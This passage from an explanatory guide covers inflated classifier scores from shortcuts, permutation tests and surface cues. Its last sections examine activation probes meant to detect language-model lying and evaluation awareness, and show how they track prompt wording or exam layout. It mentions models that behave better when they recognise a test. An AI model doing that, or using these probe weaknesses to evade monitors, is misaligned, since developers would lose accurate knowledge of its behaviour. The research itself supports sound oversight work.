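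Sharma saw a larger average gain, 0.024, from target encoding, which replaces a category with the average label of its items. The categories were meaningless, but each had only about five items, so a test item's own label affected its encoding. In a further test with logistic regression, the gain was 0.059 with about two items per category and 0.006 with about fifty. By contrast, Sharma and Roth found that rescaling features using the whole dataset made almost no difference. Rescaling never uses the labels, so a team short of time should check the other sources of inflation first.

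### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test compares a score with what the same procedure achieves when there is nothing to learn:

1. Run the whole procedure on the real data and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the items, which breaks any link between the two, and run the whole procedure again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times. Steinert and colleagues recommend at least 999.
4. Count the shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one.

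A label-shuffling test has to repeat every choice the team made. If the team tried fifty classifiers and kept the best, each shuffled run must do the same. On 40 balanced items, the best score in each shuffled run will then average about 0.68, so the real best score of 0.68 will look ordinary. If the team shuffles labels only for the classifier it has already picked, the p-value will be about 0.02.

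Steinert and colleagues tried the test on artificial data with a weak but real signal. Each item had ten features, and the two equally common classes differed by a fifth of a standard deviation on each feature. Even the best possible classifier would be right only about 62 percent of the time. They generated 100 datasets of each size, from 25 to 330 items, and ran nested cross-validation five times on each dataset with different random splits. The average p-value was about 0.3 at 50 items and fell below 0.05 only at about 230.

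They also predicted students' answers to one physics question from their other answers, using all 515 students and then random subsets:

| Students | MCC in the five runs | p-value, runs averaged first | Mean p-value of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 515 | 0.32 to 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.29 to 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.00 to 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

With 25 students, the same method on the same data could look useless or fairly good depending on the random seed. Nested cross-validation removes the bias from model selection but not this variation, so Steinert and colleagues recommend repeating it and averaging the scores before calculating the p-value. Repeating it cannot make up for having too little data, though, because all five runs use the same 25 students.

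On the artificial data, the MCC detected the weak signal better than F1 or recall, giving lower p-values at every size. Recall did worst, unsurprisingly, because Steinert and colleagues also tuned each classifier on the metric they were testing, and labelling every case positive gives perfect recall. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and Cohen's kappa (another measure of agreement) did about as well as the MCC. Since the classes were balanced, the experiment gives no reason to prefer the MCC to balanced accuracy on skewed data.

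A p-value is the probability that a classifier would score at least this well if the labels had no connection to the items. Steinert and colleagues wrongly describe it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and use it to judge whether a result will generalise, which it does not measure either. With enough data, even a very weak connection gives a tiny p-value.

A permutation test can miss some kinds of leakage. If the same people appear in the training and test data, shuffling the labels item by item destroys the link between person and label that the classifier exploited. The shuffled runs score near chance, so the leaky result looks highly significant. Shuffling the labels by person preserves that link because each person's items still share a label, so the leak raises the shuffled scores too.

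A classifier that relies on a shortcut can still pass a significance test. The detector of deceptive transcripts would get a tiny p-value, because 34 random flags would catch 16 of the 20 deceptive transcripts less than once in a billion tries. If deceptive transcripts are longer and the detector measures only length, its p-value will be just as small, because length really is associated with the labels in that dataset. The test can reject only the hypothesis that there is no association.

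## How surface differences between classes raise scores

A detector that relies on a shortcut feature, such as transcript length, can pass both a held-out test and a permutation test. This can happen even on large, balanced datasets. Shortcuts have produced scores above 0.99 on a nearly balanced dataset of tens of thousands of items.

### How a shortcut gets into a dataset

Most shortcuts appear because researchers gathered the two classes in different ways. The classes may differ in:

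- source, as when genuine news articles come from one news agency and fake ones from dubious websites
- date, as when one class consists of old web pages and the other of new ones
- author, as with the TripAdvisor reviews by travellers and the fake ones by crowd workers
- processing, as when the texts in one class keep the line breaks of their original files and the others don't

A skewed dataset invites this, because a team that is short of positives often has to find them elsewhere or generate them.

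Some shortcuts already exist in the world. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cows, which usually stand on grass. An image classifier can learn to detect grass instead, and then it fails on a cow on a beach. The paper also describes a classifier that recognised pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, this was enough for a fairly good prediction.

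A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows why held-out data doesn't help. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate the two classes: by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network used position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once stars and moons could appear in any corner. A random split could not have exposed this, because all three rules give the same answer on every picture in the original collection.

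### A rule that sees only the cue

Suppose some surface cue, such as a stock phrase, occurs in 90 percent of positives and 10 percent of negatives. A rule that flags every item with the cue, and looks at nothing else, gets 90 true positives, 10 false negatives, 10 false positives and 90 true negatives on a held-out set of 100 positives and 100 negatives. Its accuracy is 0.90, and its MCC is

(90 × 90 − 10 × 10) / √(100 × 100 × 100 × 100) = 0.80

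In a second collection, the cue occurs in half of each class. The rule flags 50 positives and 50 negatives, so its accuracy is 0.50 and its MCC is 0.

| Score | First collection, 100 positives and 100 negatives | First collection, 20 positives and 180 negatives | Second collection, 100 positives and 100 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
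| F1 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| MCC | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0 |

The middle column has the same class proportions as the 200 transcripts in the running example. In that column, the cue-only rule beats the deception detector on every score in the table that is available for both, including MCC (0.62 against 0.56).

No metric computed on the first collection can reveal the fault, because a metric depends only on the labels and the classifier's outputs. A detector that really recognised 90 percent of the positives and 90 percent of the negatives could produce the same outputs. The MCC corrects for guessing, but the cue-only rule's score doesn't come from guessing. A bigger test set from the same collection would only estimate the 0.80 score more precisely.

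Training can also favour the cue. If the best rule based on the intended property classifies 80 percent of the training items correctly, and a rule based on the cue classifies 90 percent correctly, a procedure that minimises training errors will rely on the cue.

### Memorising articles and recognising their publisher

Memorising raises a test score only when training items, or near copies of them, appear in the test set, while a shortcut also works on new items from the same collection.

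Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, measures both effects in a popular fake-news corpus on which researchers routinely report accuracies around 0.99. Its 21,417 genuine articles come from the news agency Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The corpus gives the labels away in several places:

- Each article has a subject field, and the two classes share no subject values. A classifier that sees only this field gets an F1 of 1.000.
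- The agency's name appears in 99.21 percent of the genuine articles and 0.04 percent of the fake ones. Calling every article without it fake would be right about 99.6 percent of the time.
- There are 6,251 duplicates. With an ordinary random split, 19 percent of the test articles also appear word for word in the training set.

Only the duplicates let a classifier raise its score by memorising articles. A logistic regression trained on the frequencies of words and word pairs, without the subject field, gets an F1 of 0.9935 on the untreated text. Removing the duplicates lowers this to 0.9865, and removing the agency's name as well lowers it to 0.9814. So the score stays nearly as high when no test article has a copy in the training set.

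The rest comes mostly from house style. The words that count most towards "genuine" include "said" and the names of weekdays, and those that count most towards "fake" include "video" and the credits for stock photographs. No short list of words accounts for the result, since F1 is still 0.926 after deleting the thousand most predictive ones. The classifier also learns the style from little data, reaching an F1 of 0.933 with only 543 training articles.

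A stronger model still relies on the shortcut. DistilBERT, a small neural language model, had an F1 of 0.9993 on a random split. Verma then trained DistilBERT and the best word-frequency model on some subjects and tested them on others. At matched class proportions, DistilBERT's F1 fell to 0.69 and the simpler model's to 0.94. Splitting by date instead barely changed the scores, presumably because each publisher's style had stayed the same.

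Verma also tested the models on 1,267 short political statements from a separate fact-checked dataset. The models' AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was more accurate than always predicting the most common class. The test was hard because the statements average 18 words and the news articles about 415, so even a classifier with some ability to detect falsehood might have scored poorly. But the scores above 0.99 still have no support as evidence that a model can recognise false news.

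### Which of two features a classifier follows

In the fake-news corpus, truth and publisher are almost perfectly correlated, so the labels alone can't determine which of them a model learns. In 2026, researchers studied which feature a classifier learns when two text features always occur together in training. In one experiment, one class contained only code with Spanish text and the other contained only English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the classifier sorted the passages by language.

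They ran the experiment on 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, using a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. For each pair, they fine-tuned all the model's weights on the labelled passages and also trained a probe on its activations. A single number per feature, which they call its strength, predicts most of the results, much as chess ratings predict who will win a game. Strengths estimated from all the other pairs picked the winning feature 92.4 percent of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5 percent for probes. Both features in a pair predicted the training labels perfectly, so differences in reliability can't explain which one won. Language was among the strongest features and lying among the weakest, so a classifier trained to detect lies may learn some other feature that differs between the classes.

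For a probe, a little geometry explains the result. Write u for the average difference in activations between Spanish and English passages, and v for the average difference between code and prose. Measured from the overall average, Spanish code lies at (u + v)/2 and English prose at −(u + v)/2. A simple probe therefore scores a passage by how far it lies in the direction u + v. Spanish prose lies at (u − v)/2, so its score is

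(u + v) · (u − v)/2 = (|u|² − |v|²)/2

A positive score means the probe puts Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code. The probe therefore classifies by language if language shifts the activations more than code does, regardless of what the developer intended it to detect. The derivation assumes that the two shifts add up, which is only roughly true.

Fine-tuned models are less predictable, and their ranking of features agrees only moderately with the probes'. When two features were about equally strong, around 40 percent of the training runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label. For a few pairs of features, the one the model learned also depended on how their values were combined. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to distinguish confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones learned confidence.

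The experiments are a rough guide at best, because two features rarely correlate perfectly in real datasets, the main results come from one small model, and an AI system wrote most of the code, which nobody reviewed in detail. Still, the basic finding is plausible and matters in practice. When labels fit two features equally well, a developer can't assume that the classifier has learned the intended one.

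### Guessing the training data without querying the model

A surface-only baseline tests directly for shortcuts. It is a simple classifier that is given only features such as length, word counts or format, or only part of each input, so it lacks the information the task is supposed to require. If it still scores well, the dataset contains a shortcut or something close to one.

Research on membership inference, the task of deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data, provides an unusually clear example. The task matters in copyright disputes and for checking whether a test was in the training data. Methods for it, called attacks, query the model and look for traces of the text. One simple attack checks how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to predict their training data better. To evaluate an attack, researchers need members (texts from the training data)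 and non-members. Developers of large models rarely set aside a random sample of non-members, so researchers have had to assemble them afterwards.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built attacks that never query the model. Without access to the model, an attack can't detect any trace the text has left there, so on a sound dataset it should do no better than chance. They used three simple methods:

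- Date detection looks for dates in the text and calls it a member if they all fall before some cut-off.
- A bag-of-words classifier uses the words in a text and ignores their order.
- Greedy selection picks the words or short strings that are most typical of members and flags any text containing one of them.

On all eight datasets they examined, a blind baseline scored higher than the best published attack. Some of the scores are AUROCs. The others are the sensitivity when the threshold lets through 1 or 5 percent false positives:

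| Dataset | Members and non-members | Score | Best attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and from 2023 on | Sensitivity at 5% | 0.432 | 0.947 |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised and books first published from 2023 on | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Older and newer Wikipedia articles | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Research papers from before July 2020 and from August 2020 | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
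| arXiv, all months | Papers from before March 2023 and from that month | Sensitivity at 1% | 0.059 | 0.106 |
| arXiv, one month | Papers from February 2023 and from March 2023 | Sensitivity at 1% | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| LAION-MI | Images with English captions and with captions translated into English | Sensitivity at 1% | 0.025 | 0.089 |
| Gutenberg | Old books added to Project Gutenberg before and after February 2019 | Sensitivity at 1% | 0.188 | 0.551 |

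On WikiMIA, date detection alone had a sensitivity of 0.523, better than the best attack. For the arXiv papers from all months, Das and colleagues classified a paper as a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This rule caught 10.6 percent of the members with no false positives.

Researchers had tried hard to remove such differences from some of these datasets, with limited success. One team compared only neighbouring months, but the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a file name linked to a conference deadline. The LAION-MI team translated the non-members' captions and selected images to make the two classes hard to tell apart on average, but some members' captions still contained stray Russian letters and special spaces that the translation program rarely or never produced. For Gutenberg, the team matched the books'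 publication years, but the website had changed the header it adds to each file. For example, a link that used to end in .htm now ended in .html. The blind baseline used such details.

The blind baseline's lead over the best attack varies a lot, and on three of the datasets it is less than 0.01. Some of the larger leads also depend on particular cues. When Das and colleagues kept each author's books on one side of the split, the baseline's AUROC on BookMIA fell from 0.914 to 0.803, below the best attack's. On the Gutenberg books without the headers, the baseline's sensitivity was 0.166, slightly below the attack's 0.188. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the word-based baselines learn from labelled members and non-members, which some attacks don't need.

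Even so, a published AUROC of 0.88 can't show that a model leaks its training data if a method that never uses the model can reach 0.80. Das and colleagues conclude that the evaluations provide no information about leakage. That is a fair conclusion about the scores, but it doesn't prove that the attacks find nothing, because an attack that detects real traces of training data could easily score below a good date detector.

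Later work has found the same weakness elsewhere. *FiMMIA* (2025) tested newer text and image benchmarks with simple classifiers that don't use the model and found severe differences between members and non-members in most of them. LAION-MI showed little difference, apparently because the check used AUROC, which barely changes when a few percent of the captions contain odd characters. *Leak It* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.970 on WikiMIA using only the words in the text. It also tested MIMIR, whose members and non-members should come from the same distribution. Date detection scored 0.556, close to chance, but the word classifier scored 0.646, so some difference other than dates probably remained.

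Some benchmarks now include the check from the start. *CheckMIABench* (2026) runs several blind classifiers on every split it produces, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that a blind word classifier's AUROC is within 0.02 of 0.50 in every domain it covers.

### Finding security flaws by counting words

Detecting software vulnerabilities seems to require understanding code. A classifier is given one function from a program and predicts whether it contains a security flaw. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) surveyed 81 papers from leading venues and found that 88 percent set the task up this way. They doubted that a function could be judged without the rest of the program. For example, a function that divides by one of its inputs will crash if that input is zero, but the rest of the program may ensure that it never is.

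Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours checking 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each of three popular datasets. Only 151 contained the flaw, and in every case a reader would have needed to see code or conditions outside the function to know it. For 82 of 90 functions labelled secure, the team could invent a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable.

How, then, do published models score so well? Risse and colleagues trained a standard classifier, gradient boosting, on nothing but the number of times each word occurs in a function. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares its scores with the best published ones. It also gives the score of a trivial rule, worked out from the class proportions: flagging everything for F1, and calling everything secure for accuracy. (This assumes that the test portions have the same proportions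 as the full datasets.)

| Dataset and score | Share vulnerable | Trivial rule | Word counts | Best published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, F1 | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign, F1 | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Devign, accuracy | 47.9% | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

On BigVul, word counts achieve nearly nine tenths of the published model's improvement over the trivial rule. The F1 scores on Devign are similar, but they are weak evidence about word counts because flagging every function would score 0.65. Accuracy is more useful there, and word counts achieve about 70 percent of the improvement in it. On DiverseVul, word counts barely improve on flagging every function.

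Only 39 of the 100 "vulnerable" functions sampled from BigVul were really vulnerable. A perfect detector would therefore flag only about 39 percent of the functions with that label, so even with no false positives its F1 would be 2 × 0.39 / (0.39 + 1), or 0.56. Allowing for the small sample might raise this to 0.66. The published model scored 0.96, so it must be predicting something other than vulnerability. BigVul labels a function vulnerable if a developer changed it in a security patch, but many such changes only tidy the code or adapt one function to a repair in another. A model can learn to recognize the functions changed in these patches without learning to tell which were vulnerable.

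Word counts do carry some information about flaws, however. A function full of memory-copying commands may well be more likely to have a flaw, and a classifier could use that without being certain. Earlier work that Risse and colleagues cite also found duplicated functions in datasets of this kind, so some of the 0.86 could come from memorising. Risse and colleagues go too far when they call spurious correlations the only plausible explanation for the published scores. Elsewhere in the paper, they say they have not proved that the published models rely on such correlations.

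### What surface-only baselines can prove

When a surface-only baseline does well, a classifier could solve the dataset using surface cues. Whether a particular model does so is a separate question, which researchers have studied most closely in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs, and some words in them appear mostly under one label.

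Researchers can expose this with a partial-input baseline. They delete the premises from the training and test sets, then train and test a new model on the hypotheses alone. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019), a model trained this way got 70.1 percent of the answers right, although it had no premise for the hypothesis to follow from or contradict. The same kind of model got 88.3 percent right with both sentences.

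Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether the full model mostly ignores the premise. They rewrote premises so that the correct answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, one hypothesis describes a girl riding an ox in a desert, and the rewritten premise moves her from a green field to the Sahara. They chose pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had got right, so a model that ignored the premise would usually repeat the old answer, which was now wrong.

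On 300 edited SNLI pairs, a full model was right about 73 percent of the time, and it did slightly better on 300 pairs from a related task. A word-based model that saw both sentences got 16 percent right on the first set and 24 percent on the second. The full model had clearly learned to use the premise, even though it could often have classified its training examples without it. But it was not reliable, getting only 42 percent right when the edit changed the correct label from neutral to entailment. That doesn't fit the paper's claim of consistently more than 70 percent.

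A baseline that fails is even harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues show why with an artificial dataset that has a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis:

| Code word in the premise | Implied | Contradicted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | F | D |
| C | D | B | F |
| E | F | D | B |

Every code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so a model that sees only one sentence can do no better than chance. A model that sees both can look up the label from the pair of code words without understanding either sentence. The dataset therefore passes the premise-only and hypothesis-only checks but does not test inference.

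Feng and colleagues also looked for a milder version of this in SNLI itself. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy from 70.1 to 74.6 percent, so the model solved about 15 percent of the pairs it had got wrong with the hypothesis alone. They consider the extra noun useless to a human reader. That seems true of their example, in which the word "camera" helps the model decide that a boy isn't crying. But in other pairs the noun might be real evidence, so the 15 percent is an upper limit on what this trick contributes.

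The same caution applies to DiverseVul. Gradient boosting scored an F1 of 0.11 there, which shows that one kind of classifier could not exploit word counts. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that a shortcut could still exist in the order of the words, or in a combination of features that gradient boosting missed.

One way to test whether a model uses a cue is to compare its results on items where the cue predicts the correct answer with its results on items where it predicts a wrong one. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) did this for 44 language models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*. Single words and word pairs predicted the answers well on several benchmarks, and on those the models often did better on the predictable items. The researchers call their findings inconclusive because there were many exceptions and the predictable items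 might simply have been easier.

Removing surface differences shows how much a score depends on them. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) studied detectors of AI-written social media posts about disasters. A classifier using only seven surface features distinguished original human posts from AI-written ones with an AUROC of 0.784. A detector that Zhou and Zhan had adapted to disaster posts reached only 0.733 on the same comparison. After they evened out the surface differences they had found between the two kinds of post, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.594, so most of its advantage over guessing depended on those differences.

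### When a surface cue is real evidence

Text that a machine wrote may differ from human text only on the surface, so a detector of machine-written text can hardly be blamed for using surface cues. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, work out which of them count as evidence. They examined ten collections of scientific texts with a baseline that uses 27 surface features, among them word length, punctuation and line breaks, but no actual words. Then they removed formatting differences from the texts and ran it again. These are the macro-F1 scores for the six collections of abstracts, with equal classes:

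| Collection | Original text | Formatting removed |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval24, arXiv | 0.997 | 0.729 |
| M4, arXiv | 0.995 | 0.746 |
| COLING25, arXiv | 0.951 | 0.752 |
| GPABench2, computer science | 0.940 | 0.938 |
| GPABench2, physics | 0.935 | 0.934 |
| CHEAT | 0.833 | 0.831 |

In the arXiv collections, a classifier can use formatting to tell human abstracts from machine-written ones. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, at about 76 characters a line, while the language model produced each of its abstracts as a single block. In the SemEval24 collection, every human abstract contains a double space, but only 2 percent of the machine-written ones do, so a rule that looks for a double space is 99 percent accurate. This spacing difference has nothing to do with who wrote the text, and pasting the abstracts into a web form that tidies spacing would remove it.

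Formatting hardly matters in GPABench2 and CHEAT. Their human and machine-written abstracts differ mainly in average word length. Voznyuk and Grabovoy count this as a legitimate signal because it comes from how people and language models write, not from how someone assembled the data.

They also measured whether three public detectors depend on line breaks. They re-wrapped machine-written texts to match the human format, without changing any words, and as a control re-wrapped the same texts to match the machine format. For a widely used detector of ChatGPT text, the human format reversed between 42 and 58 percent more of its correct decisions on the arXiv abstracts than the control did. (The paper's summary gives 20 to 27 percent, but those figures match the average drop in the detector's score.) In one collection of paper introductions, the machine-written texts had the line breaks instead,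 and the effect was in the opposite direction, as expected if the detector treats line breaks as a sign of a human author. The average score of RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing program, barely changed on the arXiv abstracts.

Some models can't use the formatting cue. DeBERTa, a neural language model, discards line breaks and repeated spaces before it processes a text, and it scored between 0.69 and 0.77 on the three arXiv collections. RoBERTa, a similar model that keeps them, scored above 0.99. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy tried the RoBERTa detectors on the collections without a formatting difference, their macro-F1 fell to 0.333, the score for giving every text the same label. Anyone who chose between the two models by their arXiv scores would have picked RoBERTa, which uses line breaks to classify texts.

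A cue can be unreliable even when it comes from the writing itself. A user can ask a language model for shorter words, and the next model may use them without being asked. Voznyuk and Grabovoy note that real differences in style can even reverse from one setting to another. Average word length is good evidence about abstracts from the models and prompts behind GPABench2, but much weaker evidence about machine-written text in general.

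The same cue can be legitimate for one claim and spurious for another. Someone who wants to know whether a model trained on a particular article should check the article's date, because a model can't have trained on an article that appeared after its training data ended. But membership inference attacks are supposed to show that a model reveals its training data, and a high score that comes from dates is no evidence of that. Similarly, a hospital's pneumonia rate helps predict whether its next patient has pneumonia, but a classifier that relies on that rate has learned little about reading X-rays and will be of little use at a hospital that wasn't in its training data.

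## Surface cues in detectors of lying, test awareness and harm

Developers of language models want classifiers that detect when a model lies, when it recognises a test, and when a user asks for something harmful. Researchers often build probes for these jobs because a probe needs almost no extra compute and might detect something that the model's text doesn't reveal. But a probe can rely on a shortcut as easily as a text classifier can, and the shortcut is harder to spot because the probe's inputs are thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning.

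### Training a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it updates at every layer. These numbers are the activations. To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, records the activations and fits a small classifier to them. The model itself stays as it was. The most studied kind, according to *Telling FIBS* (2026), is the linear probe, a logistic regression on the activations at a single layer and token. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) writes it as

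probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each of them, and b is a constant. An even simpler probe skips the fitting and sets w to the average activations on deceptive texts minus the average on honest ones. Either way, w is a direction in the space of activations, and a text's score depends on how far it lies in that direction.

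Studies of deception and similar behaviour often use datasets with low hundreds of examples, according to Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, note that each new model needs its own probe, and training one takes new labels. One layer of a seven-billion-parameter model they studied supplies 3,584 activations per token. With so many more activations than examples, a linear probe can nearly always separate its training examples perfectly, whatever the labels are.

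Natural examples of lying are scarce, and as Smith and colleagues argue, nobody can label them with confidence. Researchers therefore usually manufacture both classes by contrasting two kinds of text. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common recipe:

1. Take about 200 simple facts, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Put each fact in the model's mouth twice, once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a deceptive one.
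3. Drop the last five tokens of each fact, so that the probe can't tell whether the sentence ends truthfully.
4. Train the probe to tell which instruction came before.

Step 3 removes one shortcut, but the label still records which instruction the model received. Natarajan and colleagues believe such probes pick up the intention to deceive. The training data are equally consistent with that reading and with a probe that only recognises instructions about deception.

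Held-out scores can't show whether a probe detects lying or surface cues. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on different random parts of the same deception dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. The standard probe from the recipe averaged 0.689 across the same ten datasets and scored 0.374 on one, which is worse than guessing.

### Test awareness or exam format

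A model that can recognise a test may behave better there than in ordinary use, and the results will then mislead its developers. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness". Several teams have looked for it by training probes to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages. The probes did well, but the two kinds of text also look different. Many benchmark questions are multiple-choice and have a rigid layout, while users mostly type free-form requests.

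Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two properties by crossing them:

| | From a test | From ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines of dialogues from the benchmark MuTual | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats |

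The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user messages 113, so a probe could have distinguished them by length. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of user messages for each bin. This left two classes of 1,076 items each, with similar lengths. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then rewrote suitable user messages as benchmark questions, without any statement that they were a test.

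The standard probe learned from the usual contrast, benchmark questions against free-form user messages. The crossed probe learned from all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. Both read the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. The table gives the share of each group that the probes classified as a test:

| Group | True label | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
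|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue lines | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.99 on the two groups it trained on, but only 0.51 when all four groups are weighted equally. The crossed probe reaches 0.98.

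Two further checks suggest that the probe relies on layout. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user messages in an academic tone but left them free-form, the standard probe classified almost none of them as a test. Some of the early benchmark-style rewrites accidentally included answers. Before Devbunova removed these, the probe classified 55 to 70 percent of the rewrites as a test, so the answers had partly masked the effect. The results were nearly the same in the middle and late layers of the model.

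The 94.5 percent figure is arguably not an error rate, because Devbunova labels each item by its origin, which a model or a person can't always see. Someone who received a question with four lettered options would reasonably guess that it was a test, even if a user had originally asked it in plain words. Similarly, nothing in the opening line of a dialogue marks it as part of one. The standard probe therefore misjudges the origin of items in these two groups, but its answers are not obviously wrong about how the items look. Still, the answers show that the usual contrast can't distinguish a model that is aware of being tested from one that only detects multiple-choice layout.

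The crossed probe's 7.2 percent needs similar caution. Devbunova tested the probe on a random fifth of the same four collections, and each collection has only one label, so a probe could do well by learning to recognise the collections. The dialogue lines are also shorter than the other texts. The crossed probe did much worse when Devbunova ran it on 920 harmful requests from two new sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse. It classified none of them as a test. These requests look like ordinary misuse, so perhaps the model had no way of recognising them as tests, but the result does not support the idea that the crossed probe detects tests in general.

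### Changing the wording of the contrast

Other studies compare probe scores across models to ask whether larger models are more aware of tests. Two of them, by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek, found opposite trends. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, suspected that the choice of training prompts could explain the disagreement.

Noël wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, giving 36 pairs. The task text was exactly the same in every framing. For each pair and each model, Noël subtracted the average activations under one framing from the average under the other and used the resulting direction as a probe. Noël tested all the probes on the same 400 items, where the "testing" items were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" items were real user requests. Each probe's score was the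 largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, the same measure earlier studies had used.

Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size depended on the wording. Three pairs that shared the same evaluation framing gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94; 21 were positive and 15 were negative. A researcher who picked one pair in good faith could have reported that awareness rises with size, falls with size or is unrelated to it.

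With only four models, any correlation between −1 and 1 would be about equally likely if the scores were unrelated to size, so a wide spread is not surprising in itself. To test whether the trend for a given pair of framings was repeatable, Noël split the 400 items into halves and calculated each trend twice. The results agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.87, so the differences come from the wording rather than from chance in which test items were used. The correlations were also positive for some pairs and negative for others in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, although in one of them 83 percent of the pairs gave a positive trend.

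The directions also depended more on the framing than on the task. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Two directions that Noël built from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different framings averaged 0.37. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the identity of the model accounted for 0.8 percent of the variance in the score. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes with different settings and found a comparable pattern. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variance in AUROC on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0 percent on Llama 3.3 70B, far more than the choice of layer, training facts or tokens.

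### A probe with its meaning removed

Noël also tested how a probe would score if its direction had nothing to do with evaluation. Manek had built a direction from 204 questions, each in two versions, by averaging the differences between the two versions' activations. Noël kept the questions, the model and the scoring, but randomly flipped the signs of the differences before averaging them. The flips cancel whatever difference the pairs have in common, which was supposed to represent evaluation.

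These scrambled directions reached between 70 and 116 percent of the published scores. Noël tested four models with two prompt formats, because Manek's published code contained both and didn't record which one produced the results. In two of the eight comparisons, the scrambled directions did better on average than the real one. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and the scrambled directions averaged 0.220 and 0.203.

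This is partly because the score counts an AUROC of 0.3 as highly as one of 0.7 and uses the best layer out of 24 or more. Even an arbitrary direction will therefore score well above zero.

The other part is the test set, whose two classes can be told apart by their wording. A classifier that counted words in the 400 items, without a language model, had an AUROC of 0.993. The words "choice" and "choices" pointed to the testing class, and "write" and "message" to the deployment class. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595. Noël warns against concluding that word counts beat the probes, since the word classifier was trained on this dataset's labels and the probes weren't. Still, almost any direction that responds to multiple-choice format will separate these items.

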